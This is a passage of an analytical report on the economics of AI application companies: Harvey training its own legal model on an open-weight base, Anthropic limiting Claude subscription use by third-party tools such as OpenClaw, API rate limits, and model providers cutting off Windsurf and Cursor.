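Renting a model costs nothing in advance, but the customer pays for every token. Training a model has a fixed cost, which pays off if the model is cheaper to run and handles enough work. In its simplest form, owning is cheaper when

tokens moved to the new model × saving per token > fixed cost,

where the tokens are all those that the model processes before the company has to replace it.

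Harvey has published unusually full details of how it trained Tenet. It worked with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, and used about 1,750 invented legal cases. In each case, the model received a folder of documents and a short request like one a law firm partner might write. It searched the folder and wrote a memo or other document, which a second AI model graded against a list of criteria. The reinforcement learning rewarded high scores, with some preference for attempts that used fewer tokens. Harvey says it used no customer data.

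The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 GPUs for two months. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, those 216,000 GPU-hours (150 × 24 × 60) would cost about $1.1 million. Dawn Capital's *The AI cost conversation just changed* gives a rental price of $2.35 an hour in March 2026 for the H100, an older and slower chip, so $5 is reasonable for a B300. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July, so Harvey either had early access or rounded the two months up. Even at $10 an hour, the total would be about $2.2 million, less than two days of Harvey's estimated direct costs in June.

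If the new model saved half of the $2.90 per million tokens, Harvey would recover the $1.1 million after 0.75 trillion tokens, less than two days' use in June. But the $1.1 million leaves out most of what an owned model costs. Harvey also has to pay its researchers and the lawyers who write and check the training cases, some of whom it hires through outside companies. Other costs include failed attempts, the computers that run the finished model, and training the next version.

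If all these fixed costs bring the total to $20 million and Harvey replaces the new model after six months, it would need to move about 2.3 trillion tokens a month to that model to break even. In January, all its customers together used less than half that amount, so the model would have lost money. In June, 2.3 trillion tokens was 18% of Harvey's traffic, so the model could pay for itself.

Ramp, a financial technology company, seems to have reached a similar point. It is considering training its own model for the first time, and its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, told Bloomberg that the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago".

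Harvey still has variable costs when it owns a model, because it or its hosting partner has to run the model for every request. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* is therefore only partly right that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet costs $5.92 per task on Harvey's newer legal test, slightly more than the $5.62 for the original Kimi K3. The training made the model better but didn't lower its cost per task, so any saving over Claude or GPT comes from using cheap open weights.

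A company that only wants lower costs can use an open model without training it further. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because it was ten times cheaper, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% by moving work to open models and measured a 2% loss in quality, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports. For Harvey, the case for training depends on whether it makes an open model good enough for legal work that the model would otherwise do badly.

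### How good is Tenet?

Harvey's main evidence comes from its Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. As in training, a model gets a request and a set of documents, and another model grades its work. Each task has about 50 criteria on average, such as mentioning a certain fact or identifying a risk, and the model passes only if it meets all of them.

Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks Harvey kept out of training, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. The cost per passed task fell from about $52 to $30. Tenet still missed at least one criterion in four out of five tasks, so a lawyer would have to check everything it wrote.

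A model can pass almost twice as many tasks by doing only slightly better work, because a task passes only if every criterion is met. If errors were independent, a model that met each of 50 criteria 96% of the time would pass 13% of tasks, and one that met them 97% of the time would pass 22%. This strict standard makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can ruin a document.

The comparison also mixes two sources. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took the scores for Kimi K3 and other existing models from Vals, an outside testing group whose setup differs slightly. Such differences can change scores a lot on this test. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, gave the original Kimi K3 a pass rate of 26.7%, according to Moonshot's own Kimi site. That is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test, so the Artificial Analysis results can't be combined with Harvey's. The nine-point gain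 would be more convincing if one outside tester had run both models.

Results on other tests vary in strength:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Who set up the test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8% | 19.7% | Vals for Kimi K3, Harvey for Tenet |
| LAB Contracts (50 tasks) | 9.3% | 11.3% | Harvey |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | Mercor for Kimi K3, Harvey for Tenet |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | Standard setup from Crosby, the test's maker |

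The two-point gain on LAB Contracts is one task out of 50. Harvey calls Tenet's result there the best of any model, but the test is too small to separate models with close scores.

The 15-point gain on APEX Agents comes partly from the software around the model. Harvey discloses that Kimi K3 scores 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's own software, so the training accounts for about 6.5 points of the gain. Redline Bench, which tests contract negotiation, is better evidence that the training carried over to new work. Tenet had never seen the test, Harvey used the standard software, and the gain was similar, at 6.2 points.

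Models trained for narrower tasks may save Harvey more money. It trained GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, to extract information from large sets of documents, and reports slightly better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. A small Qwen model trained on invented examples of a law firm's past cases cut the cost of each search by 90%. Harvey ran these tests itself, but the savings would still matter if they were half as large. As of August, it planned to add these capabilities to its product over time.

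### Why owning a model may not last

A better general model could overtake Tenet, as happened to Harvey's first legal model in 2025. Open models are also improving quickly. In Artificial Analysis's version of LAB, Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks and its successor, Kimi K3, passed 26.7%, a larger gain than Harvey claims from its own training. Before switching to K3, Harvey had trained a version of K2.6 that Dawn Capital says did 7% better than Claude Opus 4.7 at a tenth of the cost.

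But Harvey is in a better position to start again than it was in 2025. It can reuse its training cases and grading criteria with each new open model, and the computing bill is small for a company of its size. Those materials should remain useful for longer than Tenet, which may be out of date within months. Harvey can also stop using Tenet if a rented model becomes both better and cheaper.

Harvey still uses other companies' models for difficult work. Constantin reports that Anthropic showed investors a slide about start-ups that train their own models and said Harvey needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Harvey's own plans are consistent with the claim. Pereyra said that Harvey's models would learn to ask leading models or human partners for help, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows*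 (2026).

This limits how much Harvey can save. If an owned model costs a third as much to run, Harvey has to move three quarters of its model spending to it to cut the bill in half. Even if the owned model cost nothing to run, it would have to replace half of the spending. Lawyers may resist the change. Artificial Lawyer argues that they will usually choose the more accurate of two tools, and at a flat price per seat they have no financial reason to choose the less accurate one.

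Darth Sahara reports that Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, says a company's own model often only makes it look independent. Kraning's firm has invested in Anthropic, which loses business when customers train their own models. He is right that Harvey still needs its suppliers, but a company that can move part of its work elsewhere is more likely to negotiate a discount on the rest.

Building on Kimi K3 also makes Harvey partly dependent on Moonshot. The Next Web reports that the licence allows modified versions but requires companies to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to the model as a service and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Harvey earns many times that, so if selling a legal assistant counts as providing a model service, Moonshot could demand a share of what Harvey saves. Moonshot could also release its next model on stricter terms or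 withhold the weights.

Clients may also object to a Chinese model. Harvey can run Kimi K3 on servers that it or its partners choose, so Moonshot need not see any documents, but a bank or defence company may still refuse to let its lawyers use the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the original maker's duties only if the change is significant, and the guideline for that is about a third of the computing used in the original training. The Next Web thinks Tenet falls well below this, which would leave European law firms relying on Moonshot for most of the required documentation.

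Renting a model from an American company also carries political risk. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built products on Fable 5 complained that it was withdrawn soon after release. A company that has already downloaded a model's weights is much harder to cut off.

An American open model would avoid the risks specific to Chinese models. Abridge, which makes AI software for doctors, is building its own clinical model on open weights from Nvidia, and Harvey has seen similar gains from training Nvidia's Nemotron models. Patience reports that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model. Harvey could use Muse Spark Open as the base for a later version of Tenet if it performs as well as Kimi on legal work.

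## OpenClaw, usage limits and the end of cheap access through Claude subscriptions

Harvey reduced its model costs by moving work to cheaper models. The makers of some other tools had no model costs to reduce, because users ran the tools on their own flat-rate Claude subscriptions. The best known of these tools was OpenClaw, a free agent program that handles everyday tasks and takes instructions through apps its users already have. Software developer Peter Steinberger started it as a side project. UC Today reports that he first called it Clawdbot, after Claude Code's lobster mascot, and changed the name when Anthropic made a trademark complaint.

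OpenClaw is a harness, software that gives a model instructions and tools, and it has no model of its own. Its documentation described two ways to connect Claude. A user could enter an API key and pay Anthropic for each token, or a subscriber could have Claude Code generate a "setup-token", a login credential, and paste it into OpenClaw. With a setup-token, OpenClaw's requests counted towards the subscription's limits, and the user paid nothing extra.

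This suited users because a $200 Claude plan could supply up to $5,000 of model use a month, by the highest estimate. It suited the tools' makers even better because they had no model bill to cut into their margins and could give their software away. Anthropic bore the risk of heavy use because it sold the plan at a flat rate.

### How the rules changed

| Date | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adds weekly limits to its paid plans |
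| January 2026 | Blocks outside coding tools from using subscription logins |
| February 2026 | Writes the ban into Claude Code's documentation |
| April 4, 2026 | Stops counting OpenClaw use towards plan limits and charges for it separately |
| May 14, 2026 | Announces a monthly credit for outside tools and automated use, to start on June 15 |
| June 15, 2026 | Pauses the May plan |
| October 7, 2026 | Adds monthly API credits to its more expensive plans |
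| November 2026 | Starts testing "linked billing" for outside apps |

The January block affected tools such as OpenCode, a free rival to Claude Code. Anthropic then published documentation stating that using a subscription login "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. Users protested, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*.

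In April Anthropic emailed subscribers to say they could no longer use their plan limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). The change was a price increase, although Tangermann wrote that it cut off millions of users. People could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid API prices or bought extra usage on top of their plan, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* points out. Anthropic gave existing subscribers a one-time credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and sold discounted bundles of extra usage, with the discount limited to $2,000 worth a month for individuals.

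The change announced in May looked like a retreat because it would have given subscribers a monthly credit to spend on outside tools, but it would also have left those who relied on automated scripts worse off. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that the credit would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Subscribers would spend it at API prices and lose any unused credit at the end of the month. They could already run automated jobs within their plan limits, using either the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents) or "claude -p", a command that runs Claude Code from a script. Digital Applied (2026) explains that the change would have moved both to the new credit.

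Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the Agent SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". But in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described logging in to an outside tool, Pi Coding Agent, with a Claude account. The tool warned that Anthropic would charge for each token, and the blogger confirmed that it did. The likely explanation is that apps built on Anthropic's own Agent SDK or Claude Code could use a subscription, while tools that sent their own requests with a subscriber's login could not.

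The current terms make much the same distinction. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page says the plans' limits "assume ordinary, individual usage of Claude Code and the Agent SDK". Developers may not "offer Claude.ai login into their own applications" or send requests through their users' plans. But a company may run an unmodified copy of Claude Code inside its product and let each user sign in to it with their own subscription. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

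The two autumn changes gave subscribers more ways to pay for outside tools but did not bring back the flat price. The October credits are worth $100 a month on the Max plan and $200 on Ultra, and subscribers spend them at API rates. According to TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算*, linked billing charges an outside app's Claude use to the user's own Claude account, and the user must set a monthly limit of $50 or less while the app is in testing. The October credits cannot be used for linked billing.

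Linked billing could still matter a great deal to application companies. In the first section's example, a company charged $20 a month and spent an average of $17.20 on model use. With linked billing, it could charge $2.80 and earn the same gross profit, while its customers took on the risk of higher token prices and heavy use. Those customers would also be billed by Anthropic, which sells tools of its own.

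### What it cost the people affected

The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced cost increases of up to 50 times. That can hardly be true of the most expensive plan, because fifty times $200 is $10,000 a month, twice the highest estimate of what the plan could supply. It is more plausible for a $20 plan, where the cost would rise to $1,000 a month.

Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives a smaller figure, from an analyst who used OpenClaw every day for tasks including coding and document review. The analyst wrote that this would now cost $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to fifteen times the price of a Max plan. The one-time credit would have covered eight days of this use at most. The analyst admitted to being a demanding user, so most people's costs probably rose less.

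The largest documented case is Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents. According to ChinaTechNews, it ran 1,000 agents on one of Anthropic's top models through subscriptions costing $200 per employee. When Anthropic stopped allowing this, Telnyx's chief executive, David Casem, said that paying per token would have cost "like 100 grand per day". ChinaTechNews does not name the software behind the agents, but it may well have been OpenClaw, since Casem's *Vibe coding ClawdTalk* describes building a voice product with four Clawdbot agents.

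Casem's figure is rough, but it implies about $100 a day for each agent, or $3 million a month for all of them. Even if Telnyx had bought a separate subscription for every agent, it would have spent only $200,000 a month, so the switch to API prices would have multiplied its costs by at least fifteen.

Telnyx rebuilt its system instead. By July it had 1,400 agents running on models from the Chinese company Z.AI. It used Anthropic's Fable to plan the work, open-weight models to carry it out and OpenAI's Sol to check the results. Few companies could have switched so easily. Telnyx already had somewhere to run a replacement because it owns GPUs and sells access to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on them. It therefore also gains from publicity about the model's low cost.

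### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reading

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, gave two reasons for the decision in April. He said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that capacity was limited, so Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, The Next Web reports, and OpenClaw's side accused Anthropic of locking out open source.

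The Telnyx case supports Anthropic on cost. If Anthropic's gross margin is 65% to 85%, as Nicolas says, Telnyx's monthly use, worth $3 million at API prices, cost Anthropic between $450,000 and $1.05 million to supply, while Telnyx paid at most $200,000. When he announced his move to OpenAI, Steinberger himself wrote that useful personal agents need resources and infrastructure that only a handful of companies have.

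Critics reasonably reply that the plans already limited weekly use, so it shouldn't matter to Anthropic which program uses the allowance. But a flat-rate plan makes money from subscribers who stay well below their limit. People stop to read, eat and sleep, while an agent that runs all day can use the entire allowance every week, so a limit that works for people can lose money on agents.

That explains why Anthropic would want to charge separately for automated use, but not why the rules depend on whose software a subscriber uses. In January, Anthropic had launched its own agent for office work, Claude Cowork (Axios, *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, 2026), which subscribers could still use within their plans. Axios adds that the attention Cowork received brought more users to OpenClaw, so the two products appealed to some of the same people.

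The paused May plan contains evidence for both readings. It would have charged separately for "claude -p", Anthropic's own program, which fits a concern about automation. But it would also have charged separately for using Claude Code inside Zed's editor, where a developer could be at the keyboard giving the same instructions as someone using Claude Code directly. Capacity can't justify treating the two differently. Most plausibly, Anthropic had a real cost problem and chose a solution that also favoured its own tools.

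### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers connect their ChatGPT plans to OpenClaw and other outside tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he hired Steinberger that it was important to support open source. After Anthropic's announcement in May, OpenAI tried to win heavy users over to its coding agent, Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

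Google was closer to Anthropic. In February 2026 it suspended some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding tool.

OpenAI's policy was generous, as its $200 plan offered even more use than Anthropic's by the estimate in Morales. The policy also made commercial sense, because Codex had less revenue than Claude Code and OpenAI could recruit developers who were angry with Anthropic. A tool maker that moved its users from Claude plans to ChatGPT plans would still depend on a subsidy, which OpenAI has no obligation to continue once it has recruited those developers.

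### Rate limits on the API

Application companies that pay API prices face limits too. Anthropic caps their monthly spending, at $200,000 on its highest standard tier, and limits how many tokens they can send per minute. The server rejects any request over the per-minute limit, and the customer's program has to try again later.

Weekly limits apply to Claude subscriptions but not to the API. Most paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and Max and Ultra have a separate weekly limit for Fable. Subscribers who reach a limit can continue at API prices.

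Most API customers also have to pay in advance. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains that customers who run out of credits cannot use the API until they buy more, although they can set up automatic purchases. Credits expire after a year, and Anthropic does not refund them. It doesn't charge for failed requests, but it does charge for a request that would have succeeded if the customer's program had waited longer, which can happen at busy times.

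Under the highest standard tier's limit of 4 million uncached input tokens a minute for Fable models, a company whose agents send 50,000 tokens at each step can run

4,000,000 / 50,000 = 80 steps a minute

across all its customers. An agent that takes a step every 15 seconds needs four steps a minute, so only 20 agents can work at once.

Cached tokens do not count towards this limit. The first section's eight-step coding task also averages 50,000 input tokens a step, but only 10,000 of them are new. With caching, the company can therefore run 400 steps a minute, enough for 100 agents. If the cache failed, the company's capacity would fall by 80% and its costs would rise.

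The monthly cap can be tighter than the per-minute limit. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 4 million new tokens cost $32, so a company that used that many every minute would reach the $200,000 cap in just over four days, before counting output. The per-minute limit matters mainly at busy times, and the company can't grow beyond the monthly cap without a special agreement.

### How a limit acts like a price rise

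Suppose the company can run 80 steps a minute and its customers want 100. The queue grows by 20 steps a minute, so after an hour it holds 1,200 steps and a new one waits 15 minutes. If demand then falls to 60 steps a minute, the queue takes another hour to clear. This delays agents more than chatbots, because each step of an agent's task has to join the queue again. An eight-step task that starts at the end of the busy hour finishes about 54 minutes late.

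Customers may not wait that long. The company can turn work away, pay more for priority or send the extra work to another provider. OpenAI has sold priority processing since 2025, at a higher price per token, while Anthropic's API customers have to negotiate for reserved capacity. Anthropic's Max and Ultra subscriptions include priority access at busy times, unlike the cheaper Pro subscription.

The table compares these choices for a company that charges $2 per task and spends $1.10 of that on model use, the cost of the eight-step coding task on Fable 5.2. Customers want 100 tasks, but the limit allows 80. The example assumes that priority doubles the model cost and that a second provider costs 25% more. The last column shows the rise in token prices that would reduce profit by the same amount if there were no limit.

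| Response | Left after model costs | Equivalent price rise |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $90.00 | none |
| Customers wait and none leave | $90.00 | none |
| Turn away 20 tasks | $72.00 | 16% |
| Pay for priority on 20 tasks | $68.00 | 20% |
| Send 20 tasks to a second provider | $84.50 | 5% |

If s is the share of tasks over the limit, turning them away is equivalent to a price rise of

s × (price per task − cost per task) / cost per task,

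and paying a premium k on those tasks is equivalent to a rise of s × k. Lost sales therefore hurt a company with high margins most. A company with thin margins loses little on each sale it turns down, but it can't afford much of a premium either. In the example, each priority task costs $2.20 and brings in $2, so the company would do better to refuse the work, unless the customers it refuses never come back.

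A second provider is the cheapest solution here, but it costs more than 5% because the company has to test its product on another model and keep both versions working. The company should also send whole tasks to the second provider instead of moving them halfway through, because the second provider has none of the earlier text in its cache. On Fable 5.2, a step with 10,000 new tokens and 40,000 cached ones costs about 9 cents in input. A second provider with the same list price would charge 40 cents for the same step.

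A usage limit initially raises the margin of a company that sells flat-rate plans. Each refused task saves $1.10 and costs no revenue that month, because subscribers have already paid. But the limit also makes the service worse, and the company loses revenue later when subscribers cancel.

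## Windsurf and Cursor, two customers cut off by a model provider

A provider can withdraw a model from one customer while others keep it. Anthropic did this to the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would do the same to Cursor. A rival of Anthropic was reported to be buying Windsurf, and a rival of OpenAI had just bought Cursor. Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Anthropic's models in less than a week. Cursor kept the OpenAI models it already had because OpenAI extended the deadline and then signed a new contract.

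### Windsurf

Windsurf, like Cursor, is a code editor with an AI agent. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had sharply reduced its access to Claude. Windsurf gave the details in a blog post, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, still hosts. With less than a week's notice, Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Windsurf had no direct supply of the newer Claude Sonnet 4, so its customers could use that model only with their own API keys, paying Anthropic themselves.

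Mohan said "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity", according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a conference by saying that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The two reasons are compatible, since a supplier that has to ration may well start with a customer it expects to lose.

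Windsurf already bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but it could not get enough at such short notice. It kept what it had for paying customers, so free users and people trying out the Pro plan had to supply their own API keys to use Claude. To encourage customers to use other models, Windsurf cut the price of a request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 credit to 0.75. It also offered OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a large discount and its own SWE-1 model free, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

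The Gemini discount let subscribers make a third more requests with the same credits. If a subscriber spent every credit on Gemini, Windsurf's model bill for them rose by a third while its revenue stayed the same. That would turn the 14% margin in the first section's example into −15%. Moving free users to their own API keys saved Windsurf money but made the product less attractive to potential subscribers. Windsurf has not published how many users or how much revenue it lost.

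OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and some of Windsurf's engineers, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. On July 16, about six weeks after Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, Windsurf announced that all paying customers had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Free users still needed their own keys. Anthropic's computing shortage is unlikely to have ended in the same few days as OpenAI's bid, so Anthropic probably cut access mainly because it might have ended up supplying OpenAI. The timing does not show that losing Claude caused the sale to fail or the company to be split up.

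### Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and OpenAI gave notice two weeks later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that a custom contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the last day, 76 days after the notice, which it described as the maximum notice under the contract. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already offered but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

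November 12 was also exactly 90 days after the sale closed. Perhaps the contract required any cancellation to take effect within 90 days, which would explain the maximum notice period. The contract is not public, so this is a guess.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice known as distillation.

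*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, notes that Cursor had not been accused of misuse. But Cursor handles many of OpenAI's answers to difficult programming tasks, which would be valuable for training SpaceX's Grok models, so the concern was reasonable even if Cursor had done nothing wrong.

Musk replied "I couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia report in Reuters's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* quotes him saying Cursor had "trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom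 Brown said Anthropic would increase the computing power it devoted to Claude in Cursor.

Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and his figure does not show how many customers it would have affected. If everyone used Cursor equally, and customers who used OpenAI's models did so for a quarter of their work, 5% of traffic would come from 20% of customers. OpenAI's share of Cursor's model spending could also be higher than 5%. If "traffic" means requests, and a request to an OpenAI model cost five times the average for other models, that share would be about 21%. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, adds that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Losing a major supplier would weaken that appeal even for customers who rarely used that supplier's models.

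In its help pages, OpenAI told developers that they could still use its models in the editor by entering their own API key, installing an extension for its Codex coding agent, or connecting an account with a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. But a key or cloud account would work only for chat and agents on the developer's own computer, not for code completion, automatic model selection or agents running in the cloud.

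Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* warns that developers who use their own keys would have to pay OpenAI separately. For ten of the first section's coding tasks a month, that would add $8.60 to a $20 subscription. Switching between models could also be awkward. In a forum post titled *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*, a user complained about having to turn off the OpenAI key whenever they wanted to use one of Cursor's own models.

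Cursor would have saved money when subscribers used their own API keys, but this would also have sent those subscribers to a competitor. A developer who already had an OpenAI account and the Codex extension would have had less reason to keep paying for Cursor.

### The cutoff that did not happen

OpenAI let Cursor keep its existing models after November 12, with no new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes as a reversal of the August plan to cut off access. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week.

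Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their output. It also credited technical progress by the two companies' teams but did not explain what they had done. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

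The main loss for Cursor was therefore the delay in getting new models. OpenAI released Astra, its best model, in September, and Cursor could not include it in subscriptions for at least two months. A business choosing a coding tool that autumn could not know whether Cursor would still offer any OpenAI models by the end of the year. Neither company has published a figure for lost customers or revenue, and SpaceX does not report Cursor separately in its third-quarter accounts.

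IDC argued in September that withdrawing from Cursor would strengthen Codex, because developers who wanted OpenAI's models in a good coding tool would have one fewer alternative to Codex. That advantage may have made the decision easier, but the December agreement fits OpenAI's stated reason better, because OpenAI gave up that advantage once it had new protections on the use of its output. SpaceX may also have offered it more money.

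### Differences between the two cases

| | Windsurf | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Rival involved | OpenAI, reported buyer | SpaceX, owner for two weeks |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days, then an extension |
| What the supplier withheld | Most direct capacity for three Claude models | New models; existing ones were to follow |
| Share of traffic | Not published | About 5%, according to Truell |
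| Substitutes | Claude from other hosts, customers' own keys, Gemini, GPT-4.1, SWE-1 | Claude, Gemini, Grok, Composer, customers' own keys |
| Stated reason | Not wanting to supply OpenAI; limited computing power | Past contract violations by Musk's companies |
| Supplier's competing product | Claude Code | Codex |
| Outcome | Direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for paying customers after about six weeks | New contract, with Astra, after about three months |

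In 2025 Anthropic did not want to supply Windsurf when a rival was about to own it. But in 2026 it promised Cursor more capacity, even though the tool already belonged to SpaceX, a rival that had bought it partly to compete with Claude Code, according to Fortune.

IDC's explanation is that Anthropic needs SpaceX's computing power. By Asplund's figures, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic may also have wanted to win the customers that OpenAI was leaving, but the computing contract gave it a strong reason not to antagonise SpaceX. Windsurf, like most application companies, had nothing comparable to offer.

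### Using several suppliers

A company that uses several suppliers is more likely to lose at least one of them but much less likely to lose them all. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting the company off in a given year, independently of the others. With one supplier, the company has a 10% chance of losing its only source. With three, it has a 27% chance of losing at least one but only a 0.1% chance of losing all three.

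The remaining suppliers must also be able to take on the work. If a supplier that handles 5% of a company's work leaves, the others need to handle only about 5% more. But if a supplier with 60% leaves and two others have 20% each, both must go from 20% to 50%, two and a half times as much as before. The company may then run into the rate limits described in the previous section.

Windsurf offered models from several companies and still had trouble, because its customers particularly wanted Claude. A second supplier helps only if its model is good enough for the same tasks and the company has already tested its product with that model. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money and may mean a smaller volume discount from each supplier.

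The risks of losing each supplier are also linked. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor meant that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all supplying a competitor at once. If Anthropic and Google had reacted as OpenAI did, Cursor would have had to rely on Grok, Composer and other companies' open-weight models. Using several suppliers protects a company well against a dispute with one of them, but less well against a change of owner that makes it a competitor to them all.

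### Negotiating notice

A company needs time to test its product on another model and buy new capacity. Suppose it sends a share s of its work to the supplier that is leaving, can move a share r of its total work each week and has w weeks' notice. If that is too little time to move everything, the work it cannot do adds up to

(s − r × w)² / (2r)

weeks of its whole output. If 60% of the work is with the departing supplier and the company can move 5 percentage points a week, one week's notice costs it about three weeks of output. With 76 days' notice, the loss shrinks to less than six hours. At a 5% share, the company could move everything within a single week. Long notice therefore matters most to a company that depends heavily on one supplier, though such a company may also find it hardest to negotiate. The formula assumes that the old supply continues in full until the last day.

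Advance notice also gives both sides time to reach a deal. OpenAI and Cursor were already talking in August, but they needed more than three months to agree. Windsurf had less than a week before it had to stop offering Claude to its free users.

A notice period for termination may not protect a customer if the supplier cuts capacity instead of ending the contract. Windsurf's contract is not public, but Anthropic's current standard terms provide for 30 days' notice of termination and allow rate limits with no guaranteed minimum. To be protected, a customer would need both a notice period and a guaranteed amount of capacity.

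OpenAI continued to supply Cursor with its existing models during the notice period but did not promise new ones. Relying on old models for 76 days can hurt a business in a market where the leading model changes every few months. Giving one customer notice also does not stop a provider from retiring a model for everyone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page warns that preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice, and that safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice for other models.

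A custom contract can also give the supplier additional grounds for termination. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of control, which OpenAI's standard terms of May 2025 did not list as grounds for termination. An application company that hopes to sell itself could ask to limit this right to sales to named competitors, or secure the supplier's consent before a sale closes. Neither step would have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic cut its access when the sale had only been reported.

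European law does not protect customers whose provider cuts them off. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who want to leave a provider.

### Buying through a cloud platform

A cloud platform that resells a model has its own contract with the model's maker and its own computing capacity, so a customer can sometimes keep using the model after losing its direct supply. Windsurf kept some Claude capacity this way. Reserving more in advance would have protected it better, but a company pays for reserved capacity whether or not it needs it.

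Switching to a reseller can also be expensive. To break even on full use of its Ultra plan, Cursor needed to buy tokens at half the list price. If it had that discount and lost it by moving to a cloud platform that charged list prices, it would have paid twice as much for the same tokens.

The model's maker still has some control, because a reseller needs its permission to sell the model. OpenAI recommended cloud platforms to Cursor's users, who would have had their own accounts, but did not say whether Cursor could have bought the same models through Azure for all its subscribers. The cloud companies may also have reasons to refuse, since Microsoft and Google have competing coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Antigravity. Open-weight models avoid this problem if their licence allows the company's use and they are good enough for the work.

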